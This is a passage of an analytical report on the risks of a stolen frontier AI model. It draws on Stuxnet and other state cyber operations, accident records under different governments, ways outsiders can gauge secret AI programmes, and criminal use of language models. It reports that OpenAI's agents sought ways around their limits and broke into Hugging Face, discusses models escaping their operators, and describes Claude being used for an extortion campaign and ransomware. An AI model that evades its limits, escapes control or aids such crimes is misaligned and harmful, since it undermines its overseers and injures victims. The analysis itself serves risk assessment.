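Sanger reports that after the worm escaped, a briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified it. The briefer added that "we don't know if we were part of that activity". If that is accurate, one partner had altered a weapon already in use and the other could not say exactly how. Obama replied that he didn't think they had enough information, but he ordered the attacks to continue. The programme had senior oversight, since the president was making the decisions himself.

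He could not have stopped the copies already running. Langner found nothing in the worm that would let its builders switch off the code inside an infected controller. Someone would have had to reprogram each controller, and the engineers who could do that worked for Iran. In August 2010 Iran blocked the worm's connections to its control servers, so the attackers could no longer update it there either.

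### Did the care work?

What happened outside Iran supports the view that Stuxnet's safeguards reduced the harm it did. The limits on its spread failed, but its check that it had reached the intended target seems to have worked, and owners of infected computers mostly just had to remove it. A cruder weapon that reached tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, some of them running factories or power stations, could have killed people.

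On the other hand, Stuxnet's builders gave their enemies a working example to study. Langner lists techniques a reader could learn from the code, including how to take over a controller, feed false readings to its operators and reach a guarded plant through its contractors. He expected other states to copy these methods and thought even attackers without a state's resources could use some of them, because most power stations and chemical plants use similar standard equipment. Symantec, however, expected few attackers to manage anything comparable.

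Both were partly right. Attacks of this kind have stayed rare, but in 2017 hackers attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton. The American government later tied the malware to a Russian state research institute. It is unknown whether Triton's developers learned anything from Stuxnet.

Stuxnet's builders took great care over what the worm would do to machinery but too little over where it would spread. They could have foreseen the exposure, because they were putting their best code on computers that belonged to their target's suppliers, and each new way of spreading made discovery more likely.

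### Russian and Chinese operations

Russia's SolarWinds operation was at least as restrained in its design as Stuxnet. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to network software from SolarWinds, an American company. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed it. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to exploit. The code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, and the operators could permanently shut down a copy by remote command, which Stuxnet's builders could not do on an infected controller.

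This restraint also helped the hackers stay hidden, and thousands of customers still had to check or rebuild their networks. The hackers wanted information and had no reason to break anything, so comparing their operation with an act of sabotage is rather generous to Russia.

The attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, look much less careful. A group that the United States and its allies linked to China's Ministry of State Security began exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange around January 2021, at first against selected targets. In the days before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, hackers broke into servers on a massive scale. They left web shells on many of them, which are small programs that let someone control a server remotely and that other criminals might also find and use. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds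 of American servers whose owners had not removed them.

China denied responsibility. Several other hacking groups were exploiting the same flaws by early March, so the group that Western governments blamed may not have left all of those servers open. But if that group started the rush because it knew a patch was coming, it put its own access ahead of the safety of tens of thousands of strangers.

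Any ranking of countries by care depends on which operations are compared. From these three alone, one might rank Russia as the most careful, the United States and Israel next, and China last, but including NotPetya would reverse part of that order. Russian military hackers released this destructive malware in 2017. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and crippled the shipping firm Maersk. Russian agencies have therefore run both one of the most selective operations on record and one of the most reckless. NotPetya spread partly with a tool that someone had taken from the NSA and published, so an American failure to guard dangerous code made the Russian attack worse.

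These cases are too few to show whether democracies run safer cyber operations. They are also a biased sample. Stuxnet is famous because it spread beyond its target, and any Western, Russian or Chinese worm that stayed inside its target may still be secret. The differences between these operations probably have more to do with the agency, its aim and how rushed it was than with the type of government.

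### From a worm to an AI model

Stuxnet's builders could specify the exact conditions under which the worm would act, and its code followed the same steps on every machine. The operator of a frontier model can restrict which tools and networks the model uses, but cannot list in advance everything it might do with them. An agency's skill at writing a precise worm is therefore weak evidence that it would be good at controlling a model.

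A stolen model should in one way be easier to contain than Stuxnet, because it can be useful on isolated servers, while Stuxnet had to copy itself to reach Natanz. But Stuxnet never looked for a way around its limits, whereas OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

The habits of the people behind Stuxnet are more likely to carry over to frontier AI than the technology is. Under pressure to slow Iran down, Stuxnet's builders loosened limits that had made an earlier version safer, and the president continued the attacks after learning that the worm had escaped. An agency that used a frontier model to break into foreign networks would face similar pressure to give the model more access whenever a cautious setup produced too little. If the agency tested only how well the model broke into those networks, as the American laboratories tested whether the worm broke centrifuges,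 it would learn very little about what the model might do if it escaped.

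## Do authoritarian states have more technological accidents?

Secret cyber operations are too few to rank countries by how careful they are. Industrial and transport accidents are much more common, and researchers have compared them across dozens of countries.

The best-known attempt to apply this record to AI is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Drexel and Kelley (2023), two researchers at the Center for a New American Security. They argued that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China" because authoritarian states tend to turn small mistakes into disasters. They thought theft would add to the danger, since advanced models are easy to steal and whoever adapts them might remove their safety features. If they are right, a stolen model would be riskier in China even if the engineers running it were as careful as the Americans who built it.

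### Drexel and Kelley's argument

The argument starts with Chinese officials, who risk their careers if they report problems to their superiors and so hide them until they grow too large to hide. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed early reports for years, and many of them won promotion even after others knew what they had done. The government also covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months.

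The state then silences the people who might complain. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". If the public never hears about an accident, nobody demands reform, and companies have little to lose by neglecting safety. Drexel and Kelley link this to a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

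Finally, authoritarian states put national targets ahead of caution. Drexel and Kelley cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. They add that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the country in the lead. But that would also apply to a democracy that was behind.

The essay collects cases that support its argument, and some are poor examples. The one-child policy, for instance, did great harm, but it was a deliberate policy, not an engineering accident. Drexel and Kelley also concede that the United States faces a high risk of damaging AI failures because it builds the most capable systems.

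The paper's description of Chinese optimism about AI is also out of date. A year later the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift in how China's AI specialists viewed safety, and Chinese standards officials have since written at length about models escaping human control.

### How often do accidents happen?

Statistical studies give little support to the idea that authoritarian government itself causes more accidents. The closest evidence concerns corruption. In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) used a panel of 98 countries and found that those with more corrupt governments had more industrial, transport and other man-made disasters. Corrupt officials sell licences to people unqualified to fly planes or run factories, and they favour big construction projects over maintenance because construction offers more bribes.

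Yamamura's method largely can't test whether democracy matters. He gave every country its own baseline, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same over time, including a stable political system. His results therefore come from changes within countries, such as a government becoming more corrupt. Corruption is common in autocracies, but many democracies have it too, and Singapore, which falls short of liberal democracy, has very little.

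Opening up to trade may also matter. *Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) compared 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found more major industrial accidents in more globalised economies. Policies such as removing trade barriers had a stronger effect than trade itself. Opening up could help explain China's bad years, when it was rapidly opening its economy, but the same explanation would apply equally to India or Bangladesh.

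Nuclear accidents are too rare for this kind of study. The three best-known reactor meltdowns were at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan. Two happened in democracies, but democracies also ran most of the world's reactors.

### How many people die?

There is better evidence on what happens after a disaster begins. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) covers annual disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

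Natural disasters are useful here because government carelessness can't cause an earthquake. Differences in deaths come from factors such as building standards, warnings and rescue work. Yamamura cites the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which destroyed 7,000 classrooms and killed nearly 10,000 schoolchildren. When parents complained about shoddy construction, local officials offered them money for their silence, and the central government told the press not to investigate the schools.

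Elections alone may not be enough, because a democratic government also needs competent, reasonably honest officials to enforce its building codes. In any case, Kahn's result is better evidence of how well a government would handle an AI accident than of how likely it is to have one.

*The Risk Implications of Globalisation* found a similar pattern in industrial accidents. Among the 105 major disasters it examined, significantly more people died per accident in industrialising countries than in developed ones. Many industrialising countries are also authoritarian, so simply comparing autocracies with democracies would partly compare poor countries with rich ones.

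### Do political connections kill workers?

The most detailed evidence for Drexel and Kelley's mechanisms comes from within China. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly traded companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. Their data covered 1,332 workplace deaths over 1,475 company-years (one company observed for one year). They counted a company as politically connected if a top executive had held a senior government post, such as mayor of the city where the company was based.

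Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate elsewhere. Death rates within single companies were also higher when they had connected executives, so the difference can't be explained only by dangerous companies hiring such executives.

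Connections seem to have protected companies from inspectors. In years without a fatal accident, newspapers reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at others, but in years with one, the rates were the same. Investors apparently valued the connections, because after a fatal accident the share prices of connected companies fell by up to 9% relative to those of other companies.

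Regulators could weaken this effect. Starting in 2005, some provinces tied officials' promotions to meeting safety targets. Death rates then fell, mainly at connected companies. Provinces chose whether to adopt these rules, so Fisman and Wang call this evidence only suggestive.

Fisman and Wang did not compare China with any democracy, and companies in democracies also hire former officials to deal with their old colleagues. Still, the finding matters for a stolen model because a company running one for the state would be about as well connected as a company can be. An inspector who hesitates to visit a former mayor's chemical plant would probably not demand access to an intelligence project.

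### Counting accidents that nobody reports

All these studies depend on someone reporting the accidents. Suppose an open state and a secretive state each have 100 accidents in a year. In each state, ten are major and kill 100 people each, and 90 are minor and kill two each. Both states report all ten major accidents, because those are hard to hide, but the open state reports 80 accidents in total and the secretive one reports 30.

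| | Open state | Secretive state |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents reported | 80 | 30 |
| Actual deaths per accident | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per reported accident | 14.3 | 34.7 |

A researcher using the reports would wrongly conclude that the open state has nearly three times as many accidents and that each accident in the secretive state kills more than twice as many people. The second error favours Drexel and Kelley's argument, so it should worry anyone who compares deaths per accident between countries.

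Hiding accidents can also cause more of them later. Suppose engineers can fix only the causes of accidents they hear about, and every two fixes prevent one accident the next year. The open state would then have 60 accidents that year and the secretive one 85. This effect is the strongest part of the disaster amnesia argument, although it assumes that engineers learn only from public reports. A ministry that hides an accident from newspapers might still tell its own engineers.

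Disclosure rules can greatly affect how many accidents are reported. When the Chinese government tightened its rules in 2008, the share of listed companies that reported at least one workplace death rose eightfold in a year. Workplaces are very unlikely to have become eight times as dangerous in that time, so most of the increase probably came from fuller reporting.

Officials can also adjust the numbers to protect their careers. In 2004 the central government began giving each province a "death ceiling" for several kinds of accident, and officials in provinces that exceeded it risked losing promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that many more provinces reported deaths just below their ceiling than just above it. If a ceiling were 100, honest reporting would produce about as many provinces with 101 deaths as with 99, so the gap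 suggests that somebody was hiding or reclassifying deaths.

But Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive on to city officials. These are reported deaths too, so some of the improvement may be false. The pressure probably made some workplaces safer and also led to more false reporting.

### Three pairs of disasters

Famous accidents are a bad way to measure how often accidents happen, but they show how similar failures unfold under different governments.

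Before the Chernobyl and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, engineers knew something about a hazard that operators were unaware of. Soviet engineers starting up a Chernobyl-type reactor in Lithuania in 1983 noticed that inserting its control rods could briefly raise its power. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 apparently did not know this. Boeing's manuals for pilots omitted the software that could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

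The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for almost three days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and at first it blamed the operators. Each Boeing 737 MAX crash was public within hours, and Congress later published damning internal Boeing messages. But after the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet, and still let the planes fly. After the second crash, China grounded them two days before the United States did.

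Military secrecy made the next two accidents harder to uncover. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific in 1954, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout hit inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The American authorities announced that the islanders were well, although some had radiation sickness. The full story began to come out about two weeks after the test because the boat had returned to Japan, where reporters could interview the crew.

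India and China were both poor when they had their worst industrial disasters. In 1975 a typhoon burst the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China. Estimates of the dead range from 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the government kept its records of the death toll secret until 2005. A hydrologist, Chen Xing, had criticised the region's dam building, and officials had removed him from his post. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings about the plant since 1982. India's press was free to print them, but neither the company nor the government acted in time.

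In all three pairs, the authoritarian government hid more information or hid it for longer. The case that the democracies were more careful beforehand is much weaker.

### Near misses in the American armed forces

Democracies can hide accidents too, especially military ones. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified records and interviewed veterans to find out how safely the United States had handled nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls that senior leaders had known little or nothing about.

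One incident happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly, so it sent pilots running to planes armed with nuclear weapons, as if a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

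Sagan argued that the armed forces learned less from such incidents than they could have because officers had strong reasons to protect their units' reputations. Drexel and Kelley describe something very similar in China. In the United States, though, Sagan could eventually get the records and publish them, about 30 years after the incidents. Few researchers have had comparable access to Soviet or Chinese records, so those forces may have had many more close calls than the American forces, or fewer.

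In *Machine Failing*, another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding, studied the role of software in American military accidents. His cases include Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Ding traced such accidents to how the military had bought and developed the software, often years earlier, with too little feedback from the people who would use it. Democratic government did not prevent these failures. An army that received a stolen model could repeat the mistake on a larger scale, since its soldiers would have no contact with the engineers who trained the model.

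### How Chinese mines and airlines became safer

If authoritarian government made an industry dangerous, China's industries should have remained dangerous under the Communist Party. Coal mining was once among the most dangerous. In 2003, 30 times as many workers died per tonne of coal in Chinese mines as in South African ones, a figure that Dawn's *Chinese companies’ political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015) attributes to Fisman and Wang.

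Official figures show that Chinese coal mining has become much safer. In 2002, nearly 7,000 miners died, about five for every million tonnes of coal. In 2021, 178 died, or 0.044 per million tonnes, even though output had more than doubled. At the 2002 rate, about 20,000 would have died that year. The rate rose to about 0.09 in 2023, when an open-pit mine collapsed and killed 53 people, but that was still only about 2% of the 2002 rate.

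Some of this must be false reporting. But even if ten times as many miners died in 2021 as the government admitted, and the 2002 count was complete, the death rate would still have fallen by more than 90%. If officials also hid deaths in 2002, as they probably did, the real improvement was larger.

The government closed most of the country's small mines, cutting the total from about 25,000 in 2005 to fewer than 5,000. The coal ministry had once been responsible for both raising output and protecting miners, but in 2001 the government made a separate agency responsible for safety, and this agency became a full ministry in 2005. From 2004, coal companies also had to set aside money for safety. These are ordinary regulatory reforms that a government can make without elections.

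China was also getting richer, and the United States went through something similar. In 1907 accidents in American coal mines killed 3,242 people, about seven per million tonnes, a higher rate than China's in 2002. America was already a democracy, at least for white men, but it was much poorer and its mines had more primitive equipment.

Chinese airlines also became safer. Crashes near Guilin in 1992 and Xi'an in 1994 killed 141 and 160 people. After a crash at Yichun killed 44 in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew more than 100 million hours before their next major accident, the March 2022 crash of a China Eastern jet with 132 people on board. By contrast, the European Union banned every airline from Indonesia, a democracy, in 2007 and did not readmit the last of them until 2018.

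China made flying very safe, with a lot of foreign help, but it did not become open about accidents. Its airlines flew mostly Boeing and Airbus planes, its regulator adopted international standards, and an airline with a bad safety record could lose its routes to other countries. American investigators also have a right to take part in the investigation when an American-built plane crashes abroad. Even so, more than three years after the China Eastern crash, the regulator was still withholding its findings, claiming that releasing them could endanger national security.

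High-speed rail is a similar case. After a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, the Chinese government cut train speeds, punished officials and, two years later, abolished the railway ministry. The network has since grown to several times its former length without another crash on that scale. Yet Drexel and Kelley cite the collision as an example of a scandal that led to little reform. They praise the American response to the 2023 train derailment in Ohio, although the main federal rail safety bill that followed expired without passing.

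### Does the record carry over to AI?

The evidence is strongest that authoritarian governments hide accidents for longer. There is also fairly good evidence that more people die in their disasters, although income explains some of the difference. The claim that they have more accidents has the weakest support, since the better studies attribute accidents to corruption and protection from inspectors, and Chinese mines and airlines became far safer while the same party stayed in power.

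Concealing an accident would do more harm with AI than with a coal mine. A mine collapse is over quickly and kills people nearby, but a model that had escaped its operators could keep copying itself or attacking other computers while officials decided whom to tell. A three-day delay like the one at Chernobyl might do more harm than the original mistake. But if the model attacked foreign companies, other countries would soon find out, as Sweden did when it detected Chernobyl's fallout.

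China can also learn from accidents that others disclose. Its latest AI safety framework already cites escapes like those that American companies disclosed in 2026. Chinese engineers can read about OpenAI's mistakes without a free press at home, but American engineers may never hear about China's. Secrecy in China could therefore make American AI less safe, even if it did little to slow learning inside China.

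Mining is a less hopeful precedent for the operator of a stolen model. Beijing had many thousands of miners' deaths to learn from, and it could count them, compare provinces and threaten officials' careers. Few regulators have a comparable record of models disobeying their operators. A ceiling on AI incidents would also be very easy to meet by not reporting any.

Aviation safety depended even more on outsiders, who could inspect planes, share crash data and ban careless airlines from their airports. A secret project using stolen weights would have no such outside checks, whichever government ran it. If the project were American, there would be some chance that a court, a congressional committee or a historian would eventually expose its accidents, but that could take 30 years, as it did with the bear incident in Minnesota.

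## What can outsiders learn about a secret AI program?

A state that ran a stolen frontier model would try to hide the project. But the project would still need chips, electricity, software and staff, so outsiders might discover that it existed and roughly what it was for. They would find it much harder to discover how carefully the staff tested the model.

### What the open sources show

Procurement notices are probably the richest public source on how the Chinese army uses AI. Researchers learned from them that the army was buying systems built on DeepSeek's models. A tender shows what a unit wanted, but not whether the unit received it. The army also has no reason to advertise its most secret purchases.

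Patents are also limited evidence. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* reports that, according to patents and tenders, organisations tied to the army wanted or used Huawei's chips. But a patent can describe something nobody has built, and China keeps its defence patents secret.

Technical papers are more useful because they can include test results. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese military and security researchers building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. But researchers prefer to publish what worked, and anyone with access to a stolen model would have to leave that model out of the paper. Standards show what tests an organisation is supposed to run, not whether it runs them, and China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents might not apply to the army.

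Job advertisements can expose an organisation that wants to stay hidden. In 2020 an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth used them to link several companies on Hainan island to state hacking. The next year, American prosecutors charged three Chinese intelligence officers and a hacker who had allegedly worked through one of those companies. An advertisement for someone to test models for dangerous behaviour would be good evidence of care, but a careful agency might not post one, because it can also recruit quietly through universities.

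Satellite images show the size of a data centre. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI used them, along with building permits, to estimate that several American sites would soon draw a gigawatt of power each. But the images don't show how careful an operator is, and they wouldn't reveal a few servers running a stolen model.

Leaks can reveal daily habits that nobody meant to publish, as i-Soon's chat logs did. But leaks are a biased sample, because organisations with poor security leak more and leakers often have a grievance.

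### What Chinese military writers worry about

Outsiders can learn from military journals what experts consider a problem. Bresnick (2024) studied Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for the CSET paper *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He searched a large academic database for titles and abstracts that paired AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability", and read the 130 relevant articles. He then concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Of these, 20 were by people affiliated with the army, 16 by defence-industry researchers and 12 by academics at civilian universities. The other 11 had different affiliations or none listed.

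Many of the writers thought AI systems were too hard to explain, predict or control. They feared that autonomous weapons might hit civilians or friendly troops, and that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. Some warned that an enemy could doctor a model's inputs to cause errors or tamper with its training data.

The writers also doubted China's testing. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and some writers complained that tests were expensive and that China lacked standards for them. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so the army has little combat data, and researchers at a naval academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. The writers proposed standard test datasets, dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment, and testing each component before connecting it to the others.

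Bresnick acknowledges that even army authors may not know about the latest systems, and that those who do would be unlikely to discuss them publicly. He also treated their recommendations as signs of the army's weaknesses, because openly criticising the army can damage a career. That is reasonable, but a researcher who calls for a new test site may only want the funding for it.

His method may also make Chinese experts look more worried than they are. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and searching for "strategic stability" will turn up people who worry about escalation. Nearly all of the articles also predate ChatGPT, so they are mostly about autonomous weapons and image recognition and are weak evidence of how the army would treat a frontier language model.

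### What later studies added

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It found that military writers were worried about hidden backdoors, models that make things up, and officers who see only the options an AI system presents. The study found little about uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

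Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Army researchers were uninterested in these risks, discussed them only in classified journals, or thought civilian experts were already covering them.

The silence on escalation and loss of control in the articles RAND reviewed may also come partly from where the researchers looked, rather than from the army losing interest. The writers Bresnick studied did discuss these risks, but the two studies searched different sources. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Modern Defense Technology*, and an essay on runaway AI would be out of place in an engineering journal. The RAND researchers could also read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles.

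After studying what experts write, CSET turned to what the army tries to buy. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they took as a sign of experiments and prototypes. The short deadlines could mean that the army cuts corners, or that it sensibly tries things on a small scale before relying on them.

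The requirements that Probasco and colleagues quote are mostly about performance. One tender required cameras that could recognise a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. None of the quoted tenders required tests of whether a model would resist its operators, but many were for sensors and surveillance equipment, where such a test would make little sense. The researchers had no data on how any of the systems performed in tests or in use. The tenders are no longer online, and their report doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the findings.

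The army could buy testing tools. Defense One (2025) describes RealSafe, a product from the Chinese company RealAI that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model and checks how well the model handles them. This kind of test is useful against an enemy who tries to fool the army's AI, but it would not show whether a model might deceive the army.

None of these studies describes how the Chinese army tests a language model before using it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody can accurately measure even the extent of the army's AI use without more reliable access to information.

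### Does worry lead to careful practice?

Published principles don't necessarily show how a program operates. The Pentagon published principles for responsible AI, but auditors still found projects that hadn't followed them. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he cites influenced the army. If anything, their complaints about missing standards are evidence that Chinese testing was poor at the time.

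On the other hand, an army is better able to fix these problems if its experts can describe them. The articles therefore slightly raise our estimate of the army's ability to be careful, while slightly lowering our estimate of how careful it was in 2022.

Official promises are weaker evidence still. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (War on the Rocks), Lim (2026) observes that the Chinese army's newspaper has promised for years that human commanders will keep final authority, and doubts that the promise will last. An army gives up nothing by printing such a promise. Delaying a useful weapon because it had failed a safety test would be much better evidence.

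### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Past intelligence failures show how badly outsiders can misjudge a secret programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that operated under civilian cover, many of them through a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

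Western governments had suspicions about the programme, and the CIA blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on weapons research, according to The Spectator (1993). But they did not grasp how big the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and told the Americans more.

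One mistake was to take the lack of public information as evidence that there was no weapons programme. The Soviet Union published nothing about one, and some Western scientists found its innocent explanation for the anthrax outbreak plausible. The other mistake was to assume that the rival thought the same way. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and this probably made a huge Soviet programme harder to imagine. Soviet leaders made the same mistake. They were still working on such weapons, so they didn't believe that the Americans had really stopped.

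Defectors' knowledge is also limited. According to a National Defense University paper, even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Similarly, a defector from a laboratory that held a stolen model might be able to describe the tests run on the model without knowing what the leadership planned to do with it.

### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found only old, abandoned chemical shells and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its main stockpiles in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

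Here analysts assumed the worst, with some reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had believed, and the agencies were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

Defectors made the 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons worse. An Iraqi known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories and admitted in 2011 that he had made them up. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. He was largely right, but this part of his account had little effect on the assessment.

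Saddam Hussein was deliberately vague about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he wanted Iran to think it might. Analysts assumed he was hiding stockpiles, and when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found none, some American officials took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. A state that concealed its AI tests might likewise be hiding the fact that it had the model, whatever the tests showed.

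### Working out what silence means

A programme's silence about safety results is evidence of how careful it is only if careful and careless programmes stay silent at different rates. The table uses hypothetical publication rates and an assumed 50% chance that a programme is careful before anyone looks for published results.

| Programme | Careful ones that publish | Careless ones that publish | Chance of care, if silent | Chance of care, if it publishes |
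|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling to the public | 70% | 20% | 27% | 78% |
| Army research institute | 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| Secret project with a stolen model | 0% | 0% | 50% | Does not arise |

A company that publishes no safety results looks noticeably less careful. Silence from a secret project doesn't change the estimate of how careful it is, because it would publish nothing whether it was careful or careless.

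So an analyst should base the estimate on other evidence, such as how the same state tests its weapons or how its AI companies treat their own models. Someone who started with a 20% chance that the program is careful should stay at 20% rather than move to 50%.

The Iraq mistake, becoming more confident whatever the search finds, breaks a simple rule of probability. The estimate before looking must equal the average of the estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the company's case, 45% publish and 55% stay silent, and 0.45 × 78% plus 0.55 × 27% comes to about 50%. If finding weapons would have made analysts more confident that Iraq had them, finding none should have made them at least slightly less confident.

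Outsiders can learn something when researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. If China's best specialists in testing models all stopped publishing at once, that would suggest a secret project was using their skills.

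### What would distinguish a careful programme from a careless one

Evidence that could reach outsiders despite the secrecy can help them judge how careful a programme is if careful and careless programmes would produce that evidence at different rates.

| Observation | Suggests | Where it might appear | Innocent or misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for tools that test models for deception or escape | Care | Tenders | The buyer wants to attack other countries' models |
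| Specialists in model testing stop publishing and join a state laboratory | Care | Papers, conference programmes | The laboratory wants them to make models more capable |
| Staff halt work after an accident | Care | Leaks, a sudden drop in hacking activity | The hackers have switched to other methods |
| Staff complain that managers skipped tests | Carelessness | Leaks, defectors | The person has a grievance |
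| AI agents attack targets the state had no reason to hit | Carelessness | Victims, security companies | Another group was responsible |

An isolated network is not on the list, because both kinds of programme would want one to hide the theft.

Attacks on pointless targets are probably the hardest of these to conceal, because the state doesn't control the victims. But outsiders would see the attacks only after containment had failed, and until then a careless project that had been lucky would look the same as a careful one.

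If an observation is three times as likely from a careful program as from a careless one, it raises the probability that the program is careful from 50% to 75%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to 90%. The first two observations in the table wouldn't be independent, though, if one manager had ordered the tools and hired the specialists to use them.

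## How do criminal groups run language models?

Criminals are easier to study than secret state programmes because most of the ones we know about use somebody else's models. When a criminal types a request into Claude or Gemini, the company running the model can read it, ban the account and publish a report. These reports describe what some criminals do, but they are poor evidence of how many do it. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail remain limited.

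The table lists the arrangements criminals use, from the least control over the model to the most.

| Arrangement | What the criminal controls | Who could stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account on a commercial service | The requests | The developer | An extortion campaign that used Claude in 2025 |
| Stolen access | The requests, and who gets the bill | The developer or the account's owner | Storm-2139 |
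| Repackaged model | Also the model's standing instructions and the price | The developer, if the seller depends on its service | Later versions of WormGPT |
| Open-weight model on rented or own machines | Everything, including the weights | A hosting company, or nobody | Probably the original WormGPT |

### Accounts on commercial services

The simplest arrangement is to sign up for a commercial service and lie about the purpose. The criminal gets one of the world's best models for the price of a subscription, without managing a server, but the developer can see the requests. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, though some probably belonged to state-sponsored hackers or amateurs.

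Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for weak points, helped break in, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

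Anthropic also found a British seller offering ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The packages cost $400 to $1,200, and the seller apparently could not have written the encryption without Claude.

Criminals also use AI to find new flaws in software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an attack on a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Google's researchers believed it was the first such attack they had seen that was developed with AI. They inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook style and from a severity score that a model had apparently made up. They did not think the model was Gemini. Criminals had planned to use the attack on a mass scale, but Google alerted the maker and may have prevented this.

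Account bans are mostly a routine inconvenience for criminal groups. Google's researchers found that attackers were automating sign-ups, moving from one account to the next and using up free trials.

### Stolen and resold access

A criminal can also use an account that somebody else pays for. Companies that build software on a model usually connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code or mobile apps, where thieves find them.

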